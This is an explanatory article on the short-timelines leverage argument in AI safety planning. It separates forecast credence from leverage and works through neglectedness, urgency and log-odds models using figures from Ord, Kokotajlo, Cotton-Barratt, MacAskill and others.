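# The short-timelines leverage argument and its effect on AI timeline beliefs

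## Timelines, probabilities and leverage

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability or influence. Because the date is uncertain, a careful estimate is a probability distribution, with some chance of arrival next year, some the year after, and usually a little in the next century. These estimates matter most to people who want to prevent powerful AI from doing great harm. Many of them work in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, or belong to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited time and money.

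Since about 2020, some of these people have argued over which dates to plan for. One side holds that effort should go disproportionately to scenarios in which very capable AI arrives soon, because effort does more good in them or because nobody can make that effort later. This is the short-timelines leverage argument. It is about which scenarios to prioritize and contains no evidence that AI will arrive early, so someone could accept it and still think early arrival unlikely.

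The meaning of "short timelines" has changed over time. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord repeats an observation by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines had in mind something like ten to twenty years. Now they mean five or fewer, and many people with "long" timelines name dates only ten or twenty years away. Knowing that someone has short timelines is therefore of little use without knowing when they said so.

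### Several years for one forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is among the best-known people with short timelines. Ord reproduces his distribution for the arrival of AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in practically every kind of mental work. The most probable year (the mode) is 2028. The median, the date by which Kokotajlo thought arrival as likely as not, is 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves out a tenth of the probability at each end, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. These numbers are already old. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, puts the chance of such AI before 2028 at 35–65%. But the distribution's long tail of later dates is typical of published forecasts, and it is why one person can give different dates depending on whether they report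 the mode or the median.

Arrival cannot come before today, but it can come very late. The probability for each year therefore peaks within the next few years and declines over the following decades, with most of the total lying after the peak. Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, so "2028 is the likeliest year" and "it probably won't happen by 2028" both described his view accurately.

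The mode also depends on the length of the periods being compared. Ord groups the same distribution from Kokotajlo by American presidential term and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. The next term is the most probable, even though the most probable single year falls in the current one. Ord objects to single-number timelines because listeners hear "four years" as "three to five years", when the speaker means to allow a 10% chance of arrival within a year and a 10% chance of a wait longer than 25 years.

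Newspapers have made this mistake. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might overtake human researchers in 2027. When the group released new forecasts some months later, several newspapers reported that its members had pushed back their dates. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) replies to those reports. The group had moved to later dates, but the newspapers overstated the change by comparing an old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out.

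A forecaster may also distinguish what a model predicts from what he believes, though either could be called his forecast. Eli Lifland, another member of the group, ran its quantitative model with his own inputs in December 2025 and got a median of late 2030 for the full automation of coding. As he explains in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), his own median was mid-2032, because he suspected that the model contained mistakes and that a shortage of training data might slow progress more than it allowed for.

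### Dates for different milestones

Forecasters predict dates for many different milestones. Some concern the automation of AI research. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says an Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists, roughly, once a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. Other milestones concern general ability. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is the milestone in Kokotajlo's distribution above. Artificial superintelligence is a more advanced milestone, which AI Futures Project defines as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

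Ord forecasts yet another milestone, transformative AI, by which he means AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale. Loosely, this is AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. Part of the gap between Kokotajlo's 2030 and Ord's 2038 may be the time AI needs to get from Kokotajlo's milestone to Ord's, rather than a disagreement between them.

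The time between two AI milestones can be long even in one person's forecasts. Around the start of 2026, Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was 2032 and his median for TED-AI was about January 2035. Converting one date into the other requires forecasting how fast AI will improve once it does its own research, and forecasters disagree about that too.

The wording of a survey question can shift forecasts by decades. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, and the AI Futures Project reports two medians from the results: 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Because occupations consist largely of tasks, the 69-year gap is hard to read as a considered view about AI, and much of it probably comes from the phrasing.

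Forecasts can also differ in their unstated conditions. Two people who agree on every technical matter could still name different years because one expects a legally imposed slowdown. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not decided whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Its published material implied that they did, while some of its forecasters assumed they did not. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group chose forecasts that assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible.

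*Timelines to what?*, from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, proposes a more radical answer, which is to estimate when the most important decisions about AI will be made instead of when AI systems will gain particular abilities. On this view a milestone is a poor deadline, because some of the most important decisions come before it and others after. The probabilities therefore have a different meaning. Placing 15% of important decisions before 2029 does not imply a 15% chance that AI will reach any particular milestone by then.

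### Credence, leverage and decision weight

Three quantities in this argument are easy to confuse. *Credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim, regardless of how much the claim matters for action. *Leverage* is the expected good from a unit of effort if a given scenario is true. *Decision weight*, which combines the two, is how much a scenario should count when a person chooses what to do.

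*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, separates the leverage of a scenario from its probability. It compares the good that effort would do in three scenarios, in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and deliberately leaves aside how likely each one is. A reader persuaded that work on the 2027 scenario has the highest leverage would therefore have learned nothing about whether that scenario is probable.

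To put the two quantities together, suppose that a person divides the future into scenarios that exclude one another and between them cover every possibility. Let pᵢ be her credence in scenario i and Lᵢ her leverage in it. A unit of effort that pays off only in scenario i does Lᵢ of good with probability pᵢ and no good otherwise, so its expected value is pᵢLᵢ. Dividing by the sum of these products over all scenarios makes the results add up to one:

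wᵢ = pᵢLᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼLⱼ

Here wᵢ is the decision weight of scenario i. Any factor common to all the leverages cancels, so only their ratios matter, and there is no need to measure good in absolute units.

Suppose a researcher has a credence of 20% in early arrival and 80% in late arrival, and thinks her work would do four times as much good if arrival is early. Multiplying each credence by the relative value of her work gives 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for early arrival and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for late arrival. The products are equal, so each scenario gets a decision weight of 50%.

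Her credence in early arrival is still 20%, so it should surprise her as much as it would have before she did the sum. A fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if arrival is early would still be £20, not £50, assuming money is worth the same to her either way, which is a large assumption here. She can use the 50% to decide what is worth doing, but by her own lights it would be wrong as a forecast.

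The two numbers are easy to confuse because the formula has the same form as Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Here leverage takes the place of the likelihood. The output looks like a revised probability because it lies between zero and one and gives the early scenario more weight than the prior did. But leverage is not evidence that a scenario will happen, just as the usefulness of a fire extinguisher in a fire does not make a fire more likely.

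People with the same credences can also have different leverage. Oscar Delaney, who works on AI policy, suggests in *What timelines to act on* that people at leading AI companies and in key government posts should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all hold the same credences. Suppose a student shares the researcher's 20% credence in early arrival but expects to do four times as much good if arrival is late, once she has trained and found a job. Multiplying probability by leverage gives 0.2 for early arrival and 3.2 for late arrival, so the early scenario gets about 6% of the decision weight. She and the researcher would therefore make very different plans even though they don't disagree about AI.

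Some apparent disputes about timelines may arise because only one side is weighting timelines by importance. Ord thinks that people who talk about transformation within a few years often mean that it has a decent chance of happening and would matter enormously if it did, while more conservative people mean that ten or twenty years is more probable. Both claims are true on Ord's own probability distribution.

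### Leverage and urgency

The argument for focusing on early arrival has two versions, and its proponents often make both at once. The leverage claim is that a unit of effort does more good if AI arrives early than if it arrives late. The urgency claim is that effort for early scenarios must be made now, whereas effort for late scenarios can wait.

Delaney's reasons to act on short timelines include one about leverage and one about urgency. The leverage reason is that if AI arrives soon, fewer people will have had the chance to work on making it safe, so each of them contributes more. The urgency reason is that it is easier to switch from short timelines to long ones as evidence comes in than to switch the other way, which would hold even if leverage were the same on every timeline.

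Suppose two projects have the same leverage, but one is useful only if AI arrives early and the other only if it arrives late. If the second would go just as well when started five years from now, a person loses nothing by postponing it, so she has reason to start with the first even if she gives early arrival only a 20% chance. But if the second needs fifteen years of uninterrupted work, she can't postpone it either, and any advantage the first project has must come from leverage rather than urgency.

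How much work can wait is an empirical question, and the answer differs by type of work. Delaney himself makes an exception for plans such as community building, which take years of sequential effort and can't be rushed at the end. MacAskill and Taylor, in their note for Forethought, likewise warn that some of the work that is valuable on long timelines can't be postponed without loss. Adding urgency as a separate reason may also count it twice, because an estimate of leverage, L, may already compare effort now with the same effort later.

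Neither claim is evidence about p. Even if both were true and as strong as their proponents believe, they would give someone with a 20% credence in early arrival excellent reasons to spend her career on it, but would not justify raising that credence to 21%.

### Soundness and effect

The argument raises two questions that call for different evidence. The first is whether it is sound, which depends on whether early scenarios receive too little effort, whether effort achieves more in them, and whether work on late ones can wait. The second is whether its use has raised people's credence in early arrival, which depends on what people came to believe and why. Even if the argument is sound, a newcomer who hears her colleagues plan for 2028 could wrongly infer that they expect arrival then, and adopt the date out of respect for their judgement. People could also misdirect a great deal of work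 because of an unsound argument without changing their forecasts.

A rise in credence in short timelines also doesn't show by itself that the leverage argument influenced anyone. AI has advanced in the meantime, sometimes faster than forecasters expected. Lifland and colleagues said the largest single influence on their November 2026 forecasts was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. That estimate is evidence about AI, and forecasters would have had to consider it even if they had never heard of the leverage argument.

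## The claim that early scenarios get too little effort

A problem is more neglected the less total effort other people will put into it. If advanced AI arrives early, fewer people will have fewer years to work on its risks. In Forethought's early scenario, AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, and in its late scenario, by the end of 2035. From the start of 2027, people working on AI safety would have one year left in the early scenario and nine in the late one. If their number stayed constant, the late scenario would get nine times as much further work.

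The number of people working on AI safety has been rising, which widens the gap in effort between early and late scenarios. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time workers, against an earlier estimate of 400 for 2022. That is growth of about 40% a year, although the totals come from separate estimates and better counting may explain some of the rise. If the field grew by only 10% a year, it would do about 14 times as much work over nine years as in the first year. At 25% a year, it would do about 26 times as much. People from outside the field will also join. In a note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor expect governments, philanthropists and other institutions to spend more on preventing AI takeover as they have more time to notice the risk, and to spend the money better as they come to understand the problem.

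These ratios leave out past work, much of which is relevant to both scenarios. Suppose the field has so far done the equivalent of five years' work at its present size. Without further growth, the totals would be six years' work by the end of 2027 and fourteen by the end of 2035, and the gap would shrink from a factor of nine to a little over two. The early scenario is therefore more neglected on any plausible count, but the size of the gap depends on how much of the past work is still useful.

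### Diminishing returns

Less total effort makes each unit of work more valuable only if returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a reason to expect diminishing returns. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of a hundred, each doubling of effort has roughly the same chance of being the one that solves it. The chance of success then rises with the logarithm of total effort, so the value of one extra unit is proportional to 1/r, where r is all the effort the problem will receive before its deadline. A year's work on a problem that will receive 1,000 person-years adds ten times as much to the chance of success as a year's work on one that will receive 10,000.

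Cotton-Barratt used this to compare AI arriving within twenty years of 2015 with AI arriving in the fifty years after that. His formula for the value of extra work on the early problem, relative to the late one, is:

V_early / V_late = (p_early / p_late) × (n_early / n_late) × (r_late / r_early)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is the relevance of work done today (higher for near dates, which are easier to foresee), and r is total resources. He asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, to estimate each ratio. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, and their product is 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on the early problem was about three times as valuable as extra work on the late one, even though the median respondent thought early arrival less than a quarter as likely as late arrival.

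Nearly all of that result comes from the resource ratio, for which Cotton-Barratt had only five estimates, ranging from 1.4 to 30. With the other two ratios at their medians, the lowest estimate makes early work about half as valuable as late work, and the highest makes it ten times as valuable. Every respondent thought the early problem was more neglected, but they disagreed on whether it was neglected enough to make up for being unlikely.

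The logarithm is also an assumption, and Cotton-Barratt warns that a different rate of diminishing returns could change his conclusions substantially. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) instead models the chance of success with an S-shaped curve. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level ability in every area.) On this curve, the first efforts achieve little, the middle ones a great deal, and the last ones little again. Returns increase along the lower part of the curve, so a problem can be so neglected that one more person makes almost no difference. When Cook and Corlouer gave their hypothetical funder a tenth of the real community's money, the best plan was to save until the funder had enough to reach the steep part of the curve.

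This is a serious objection to the neglectedness premise, because it applies exactly where neglect is greatest. But in the same model, it rarely justifies betting on late arrival when one expects AI soon. That bet makes sense only if the present chance of success is low, a steep improvement is attainable within a few decades, there is little risk of another catastrophe in the meantime, and influence over AI developers either stays affordable or doesn't matter much. Someone who accepts all four conditions has a good reason to give up on early scenarios, but most people who think early arrival is dangerous accept only some of them.

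### The planner with 500 people

The urgency premise is about when people can do the work, not how much of it others will do. Work for an early deadline has to come first, because people can still change course if the deadline turns out to be later.

A 2023 discussion among effective altruists included a numerical example of this. A planner directs 500 people, the only people who will ever work on AI safety. AI will arrive in either 2033 or 2043, each with 50% probability, and she must decide now who works on what. She wants the total work on each scenario to be proportional to its probability, which here means equal amounts.

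Splitting the planner's staff evenly would not give the two problems equal total effort. If 250 people worked on each problem until 2033, each problem would receive 2,500 person-years. If AI had not arrived by then, all 500 people would spend the next ten years on the late problem, adding 5,000 person-years for a total of 7,500. To equalize the totals, she has to assign everyone to the early problem for the first ten years and everyone to the late problem for the next ten.

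The example takes it for granted that effort should be proportional to probability. Logarithmic returns supply a reason, and they extend the result to credences other than 50%. Let one unit be all the work the group does in a decade, p the planner's credence in the early deadline, and x the share of the first decade's work that goes to the early problem. Assume that the two problems matter equally and that work on one is no help with the other. The early problem then receives x. The late problem receives 1 − x in the first decade and 1 in the second, or 2 − x altogether. Apart from constants, the expected benefit is:

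p ln x + (1 − p) ln(2 − x)

This is greatest when shifting a little more work to the early problem would gain exactly as much as it loses:

p/x = (1 − p)/(2 − x)

Multiplying out gives 2p − px = x − px. The px terms cancel, leaving:

x = 2p, up to a maximum of 1

A planner who assigns a 20% probability to the early deadline should therefore devote 40% of present effort to it, and one who assigns 50% or more should devote all of it.

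The factor of two arises because work done in the second decade comes too late for the early problem, so all of it goes to the late one. Over the full twenty years, the planner with a 20% credence gives the early problem 0.4 of 2 units, or 20% of the total. Its share exceeds her credence only in the first decade, when it gets 40%. That 40% already accounts for the late problem's extra years, so raising it further because the early problem has less time would count those years twice.

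The same method works for other gaps between the deadlines. If the group will do k units of work between the early deadline and the late one, the late problem receives 1 − x + k, and the best share becomes x = p(1 + k). Suppose the workforce doubles for the second decade, so k is 2. A 20% credence in the early deadline then justifies devoting 60% of present effort to the early problem. If the late deadline instead comes only five years after the early one and the workforce stays the same, k is one half and the share falls to 30%. People who disagree about how far to favour early scenarios may therefore be imagining different late scenarios.

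Two of the derivation's assumptions are too strict. The first is that the planner must choose between preparing for an early deadline and preparing for a late one. That is true of outreach to high-school students, which is of little use for an early deadline, but much technical safety research would help whenever AI arrived, and so would better governance inside the leading AI companies. The second is that influence ends at the deadline, whereas Coefficient Giving places some of the most important decisions after the usual milestones. If preparation for 2033 still had some value in 2034, the planner would have less reason to rush.

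### Resources that grow

Forethought replies that waiting lets people accumulate resources. It puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year, which would multiply the community's money and people by 2.1 to 6.0 between 2027 and 2035. Knowledge also accumulates, as researchers train others and use earlier results to find better questions. The effort in 2035 might therefore be much stronger than any that people could assemble by 2027.

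This growth favours working on late scenarios only to the extent that present work causes it, through recruitment, training or investment. If the field will grow whatever anyone does now, growth increases k. The late scenario then receives more work from others, which strengthens the case for spending today's effort on the early one.

The derivation can separate the two effects. Let g be the amount of later work that results from one unit of present effort set aside for the late problem. That problem then receives g(1 − x) + k, and the best share for the early one is:

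x = p(1 + k/g)

With k and g both equal to 1, this is the planner's original 2p. If present effort multiplies by 2.1 while k stays at 1, a 20% credence justifies 30% of present effort. If it multiplies by 6.0, the figure is 23%. Strong growth can remove almost all of the early scenario's extra share, but under logarithmic returns it never pushes that share below the credence. Forethought's growth rates don't determine g, because they don't show how much of the growth anyone's effort caused.

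Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report contains a second model, which changes one assumption about growth and reverses the first model's result. It assumes that work on either problem attracts more work on the same problem, so that adding 1% to the work on a problem today leaves the total 1% higher at every later date. The date of the deadline therefore doesn't matter, and a unit of effort does the most good on whichever problem has had less work so far relative to its probability. The median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much work as the early one. Multiplying 3 by the probability ratio of 0.22 gives 0.66, the value of work on the early problem relative to the late one, so work on the late problem is about one and a half times as valuable.

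Cotton-Barratt regards the two models as opposite extremes and expects the truth to lie between them. His growth model requires work on each problem to grow exponentially until the day someone needs the solution, which he thinks is unrealistic. In an earlier essay for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group, Ord explained why such growth stops. He thought that an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, but only until the movement had recruited the people who were easiest to reach. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. His hundredfold return was plausible for a small movement in 2014 but is much less plausible for a field that has nearly tripled in three years.

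### Work that must proceed in sequence

Some work for late scenarios has to start early because each stage depends on the one before. Ord compares it to building a skyscraper, where even a large crew must finish one storey before starting the next. Delaney suggests that some international agreements are like this. A government that doubled its team of negotiators in 2034 would not necessarily get a treaty in half the time.

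In the planner's example, all 500 people could switch to the 2043 deadline in 2033 and lose nothing. But if some of the work needed fifteen years of consecutive steps, she would have to start it by 2028, when her plan still has everyone working on the early deadline.

It is uncertain how much work has to be done in sequence. In his essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord says he is less sure of this factor than of any other he discusses, and that examples from business suggest lead times of a couple of years at most. A two-year sequence would cause a planner little difficulty. Building a research field or training a generation of officials clearly takes longer, but people who urge an early start on such projects are usually thinking of growth as well as sequence, and only sequence makes a later start impossible rather than just harder.

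A long project is also worth less because AI may arrive before it is finished, but people easily exaggerate this loss. If a book needs five years to have any influence, and its author thinks AI has a 20% chance of transforming the world in that time, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. It is still the better choice if, without that risk, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as whatever she could finish at once. The neglect of early scenarios raises that threshold, because quick work would do more good in the cases where the book comes too late.

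### Researchers, students and funders

Both premises hold best for experienced researchers and policy specialists. These people can begin useful work immediately, and if they spend 2027 on something else, they can't get that year back. Forethought also expects that if AI research becomes automated by the end of 2027, the shortage will be of skilled people rather than money, because there won't be time to train newcomers. Its note therefore recommends that people who already know the field and want to prevent AI takeover concentrate on the nearer end of a two-to-ten-year range.

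Delaney points out that many people in AI safety are still junior and will have more influence if timelines are long. Their inexperience makes early scenarios even more neglected, because a count of full-time workers overstates the skilled work available. But because they are inexperienced, they are also badly placed to do the skilled work that is missing.

Coefficient Giving works through one such decision. Someone can take an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree, which would make her 40% more effective in each year until the end of 2036. If AI arrived at the end of 2033, the two options would be equal, since seven years at her ordinary level and five years at 1.4 times that level both come to 7. The post then replaces the single date with an estimate that 15% of the important decisions about AI will occur before 2029 and 45% from 2029 to 2036.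 By studying, she gives up her influence over the 15% but gains an extra 0.4 × 45%, or 18%, so the degree is slightly better.

The post next supposes that work before 2029 does three times as much good as work from 2029 to 2036, partly because early scenarios are neglected and partly because they are easier to foresee. Her loss triples to 45 while her gain stays at 18, so she should take the job. Any multiplier above 1.2 leads to the same conclusion. This matters because the factor of three is a guess, adapted from a 2024 staff survey about a slightly different question, and the post admits that it may be badly wrong.

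However, the student in the example is nearly ready, and could already do about 70% as much good without the degree as with it. A sixteen-year-old who could contribute nothing before 2029 can't act on the neglectedness of early scenarios, so she gives up nothing by staying at school, even if neglectedness triples the value of early work.

Funders have the weakest reason to give early scenarios more than their credence warrants, because they can choose when to spend their money. A researcher can't do her 2035 work in 2027, but a foundation can spend its whole endowment that year. For a fund with no later income, k is zero in the planner's formula, so x = p(1 + k/g) reduces to x = p. A foundation with a 20% credence in early arrival should then spend 20% of its money on that scenario. A donor who expects to earn most of their money later is closer to the researcher's position.

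Funders also have trouble spending large sums quickly. MacAskill and Taylor doubt that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027, because there would be so little time to found organizations or train staff. If AI arrives later and then progresses more slowly, funders might be able to buy a great deal of work from AI systems about as capable as human researchers, without having to recruit or train anyone. In their note for Forethought, they therefore advise funders to concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035.

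Cook and Corlouer's model still gives funders a reason to spend faster. They estimated in 2022 that the community was spending at most 3% of its capital a year on AI risk, and found that the best rate was at least 5% and in some cases 35%. The highest rate was for a funder who put the median date for AGI at 2030 and thought safety hard to achieve. With a median of 2040 and the same difficulty, the best rate fell below 10%. These results depend on Cook and Corlouer's guesses about how fast returns diminish, and MacAskill and Taylor are pessimistic about this for early scenarios. A funder who accepts both analyses could spend faster than the community did in 2022 while choosing projects that need most of a decade to mature.

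Holding money back also has some value. In one version of the model, Cook and Corlouer assume that funders get a clear warning six months before AGI arrives and can usefully spend a tenth of their money in that time. This raises the expected benefit by 36% compared with no warning. A researcher who worked on other things until the warning could contribute only six months of work.

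## The claim that effort achieves more in early scenarios

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote the fullest short defence of focusing on early arrival in a 2026 comment on Ord's essay. He agreed with much of the essay, including its advice to spread one's probability over a wide range of dates, but thought most people should still aim their work at short timelines. Besides citing neglectedness, he said that early scenarios are easier to plan for, that they are riskier, so effort achieves more in them, that people think better about things close at hand, and that work for an early deadline usually stays useful if AI arrives later. Other writers add that safety-minded people have more influence over today's leading AI companies than they are likely to have over whoever leads later.

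These are claims about tractability, or how much of a problem a given amount of effort solves. Showing that a problem is neglected isn't enough to support them, because people sometimes neglect a problem that nobody can make progress on. Greenblatt's advice also depended on how likely he thought early scenarios were. He gave roughly a 25% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Someone who gave much lower probabilities could accept everything he says about leverage and still work on later scenarios.

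### Planning for a familiar world

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the American president, the leading companies and the main techniques will probably be the same as today. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, used the term "nearcasting" in *AI strategy nearcasting* (2022) for answering strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world much like today's. Delaney counts this predictability among the reasons to act on short timelines. If AI instead arrives after a long slump in investment, through a method nobody has yet invented, it is much less clear what anyone should do about it now.

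Ord illustrates how much could change by 2035. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before he wrote. In another nine years, a financial crash could ruin the current front-runners, American export controls could strengthen China's chip industry, China could invade Taiwan, or unemployment could rise enough to transform the politics of AI. A plan that depends on knowing who runs which company is unlikely to work after changes like these.

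The advantage may still be modest. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt estimated a factor of only 1.5 for the greater relevance of present work to early AI, compared with 10 for the difference in resources.

The greater predictability of early scenarios is also partly a reason to prepare for them first. Someone planning in 2026 will find the world of 2035 hard to predict, but by 2033 she will be able to predict it about as well as she can now predict 2028. If preparation for late scenarios can wait, this is a reason to postpone it, but it doesn't mean that the preparation will achieve less when she does it.

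Ord draws almost the opposite practical lesson from the same facts. Since the world may look very different when AI arrives, he wants people to be less keen on plans tailored to present conditions and more open to ones that would fail today. In an interview with the podcast host Wiblin (2026), his example was a European or international alternative to a dominant American AI project, which would be pointless to start if AI is two years away but could be the most important thing anybody does if it is ten years away.

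Greenblatt says that aiming at short timelines makes it easier to think concretely, in "near mode", the practical and detailed way people think about things close to them in time. People think about distant events more abstractly, which leaves more room for wishful thinking and for plans that nobody ever has to carry out. Greenblatt expects several benefits from avoiding this, mostly through less biased judgement, but he doesn't measure them.

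In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, lists 39 projects he would like to see and says that the field now has plenty of work with clear goals and deliverables. But a researcher who expects AI in 2035 could take up many such projects too. The benefit comes from choosing a well-defined task, and an early deadline is only one way to get people to choose one. Ord accepts that work on short timelines tends to be more concrete, but rejects blanket advice to do only what will pay off within a year or two.

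### Influence over the leading companies

Many people in AI safety work at the leading AI companies or collaborate with them. In their note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor expect this to make safety work more effective if AI arrives soon, because the companies are more likely to adopt new methods from people they know. The companies might also listen to unusual concerns, such as the possibility that AI systems are sentient. On longer timelines these connections will probably be less useful, because other companies may take the lead, a government may run the decisive project, or development may shift to China, where the safety community today has far fewer contacts.

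Access to companies is only one kind of influence, and the other kinds may improve with time. Delaney points out that people who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to advocates of AI regulation have a political reason to work on longer timelines. Public opinion may also shift. If AI has put a tenth of workers out of a job by 2035, legislators may be willing to pass laws they would not consider now.

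Ord worries that people in AI safety will give up their principles to please the leading companies and keep influence over them. If someone else then builds AI in the late 2030s, that compromise will have gained them nothing. He also worries that a community known for predicting early arrival will lose credibility if many years pass without it, and so have less influence in the later scenarios it neglected.

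I expect the premise to hold for a researcher whose colleagues already use her results, and to be weak for someone who only knows people at a leading company. It has little bearing on people who work through legislation or public opinion.

### More risk to remove

Early arrival is probably more dangerous. MacAskill and Taylor expect that if AI research is automated soon, AI will improve faster afterwards than if it is automated later, and many of the best safety plans depend on slower change. These plans use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones, help train them, and harden important computer systems against attack. If each generation is far more capable than the last, the weaker systems may not be able to do this. Early arrival also leaves less time for research and for governments to respond.

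MacAskill and Taylor give one substantial reason to think that risk is higher on longer timelines, which is that present methods may be unusually safe. Developers first train today's models on a vast amount of human writing, and the models learn a great deal about human values from it. It would be harder to teach those values to a system that had learned only to win strategy games. AI that arrives soon will probably come from present methods, whereas later AI might not. MacAskill and Taylor still think it quite likely that overall risk is lower on longer timelines.

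Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that effort achieves more when risk is high. Risk is also high in a scenario where nothing helps, and effort there has no leverage. Leverage depends on how much each unit of effort changes the probability of success.

One common model uses log-odds. Let s be the probability of avoiding an AI takeover in a given scenario. The odds of success are s/(1 − s), and the log-odds are their logarithm:

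x = ln(s / (1 − s))

As *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) explains, this scale stretches out the probabilities near zero and one. Going from 98% to 99% is a much bigger step on it than going from 50% to 51%. Now suppose that a given amount of work raises x by the same amount wherever it starts. Solving for s gives s = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and the effect of a small change in x is:

ds/dx = s(1 − s)

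The chance of success multiplied by the chance of failure is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50%, 0.09 when it is 90%, and 0.0475 when it is 5%. Work that raises the odds of success by a tenth would therefore add about 2.4 percentage points to a 50% chance, 0.8 to a 90% chance, and 0.5 to a 5% chance.

In a natural interpretation of the model, humanity succeeds if its safety work reaches some unknown standard. If people's uncertainty about the standard follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, each equal improvement in the work adds the same amount to the log-odds of success. An improvement raises the probability of success most when the standard is probably near the present level of the work. It makes little difference when humanity is almost sure to succeed anyway, or when the work is so far short that one more advance will almost certainly not be enough.

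An early scenario then has more leverage than a safer late one exactly when their chances of success add up to more than 100%. If the chance of success is 50% in the early scenario and 90% in the late one, effort achieves 2.8 times as much in the early scenario. If the chances are 5% and 50%, it achieves 5.3 times as much in the late one. Early arrival is riskier in both cases, so knowing that it is riskier isn't enough to decide which scenario to work on.

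Delaney describes how people with opposite views of the risk might reason. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely may find that most of the remaining danger lies in unusually short timelines. She might place half of it in the earliest fifth of her timeline distribution, and Delaney calls concentrating on those dates "firefighting". Someone who thinks catastrophe very likely should instead play to her outs, which means planning around the few scenarios that could still turn out well. If humanity survives, it will probably be because AI came late, so she should work on making late scenarios go well.

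In the firefighting calculation, the share of all danger that falls in early scenarios already depends on how probable those scenarios are, so multiplying it by the credence in early arrival would count that credence twice. The share also measures the danger that exists, which may differ from the danger that anyone can remove.

In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky puts humanity near the middle of the curve, saying that AI could go many different ways and that extra effort is most valuable in such a situation. He was not comparing early and late scenarios, but someone who took the same view of early ones would have a good reason to work on them. That reason would not hold for someone who gave early scenarios a 5% chance of success, unless they were also several times as neglected as late ones.

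Other models of effort lead to different conclusions. If a takeover can happen only when several safeguards all fail, adding another safeguard removes a fixed fraction of the risk, so effort achieves most where risk is highest, even at 95%. If a takeover can instead happen in many separate ways and a project blocks just one of them, the project multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor, so it achieves most where the other dangers are smallest. In a very risky early scenario, adding safeguards could therefore achieve a lot, while fixing one flaw among dozens could achieve little. Greenblatt says that riskier worlds offer more leverage for most kinds of work, but that his view is sensitive to how much risk he thinks there is and which work he thinks is most useful.

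A commenter on Ord's essay took the difficulty of early scenarios as a reason to try to avoid them. The shorter the timeline, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment in time, and the better it looks to lengthen the timeline, for example by pausing AI development. The log-odds formula takes each scenario as given, so it doesn't cover this option. A pause would move humanity to a later scenario, and would be most valuable when success is nearly hopeless if AI arrives early but not if it arrives late.

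Some people go further and aim to maximize log-odds. This can encourage pessimists, since doubling tiny odds then counts for as much as doubling even odds. But it leads to bad choices. Someone who maximized expected log-odds would prefer a certain 6% chance of survival to a coin toss between 1% and 20%, although the coin toss gives humanity a 10.5% chance overall. Log-odds may be a good way to describe the effect of effort, but the value of that effort still depends on how much it changes the probability of survival.

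### Work that is useful either way

Greenblatt expects work that explicitly targets short timelines to transfer well to longer ones and to do little harm there. MacAskill and Taylor give the example that direct work for an early deadline also builds a research community, which can turn to other problems if AI arrives late. Greenblatt thinks transfer from longer timelines to short ones tends to be worse in practice.

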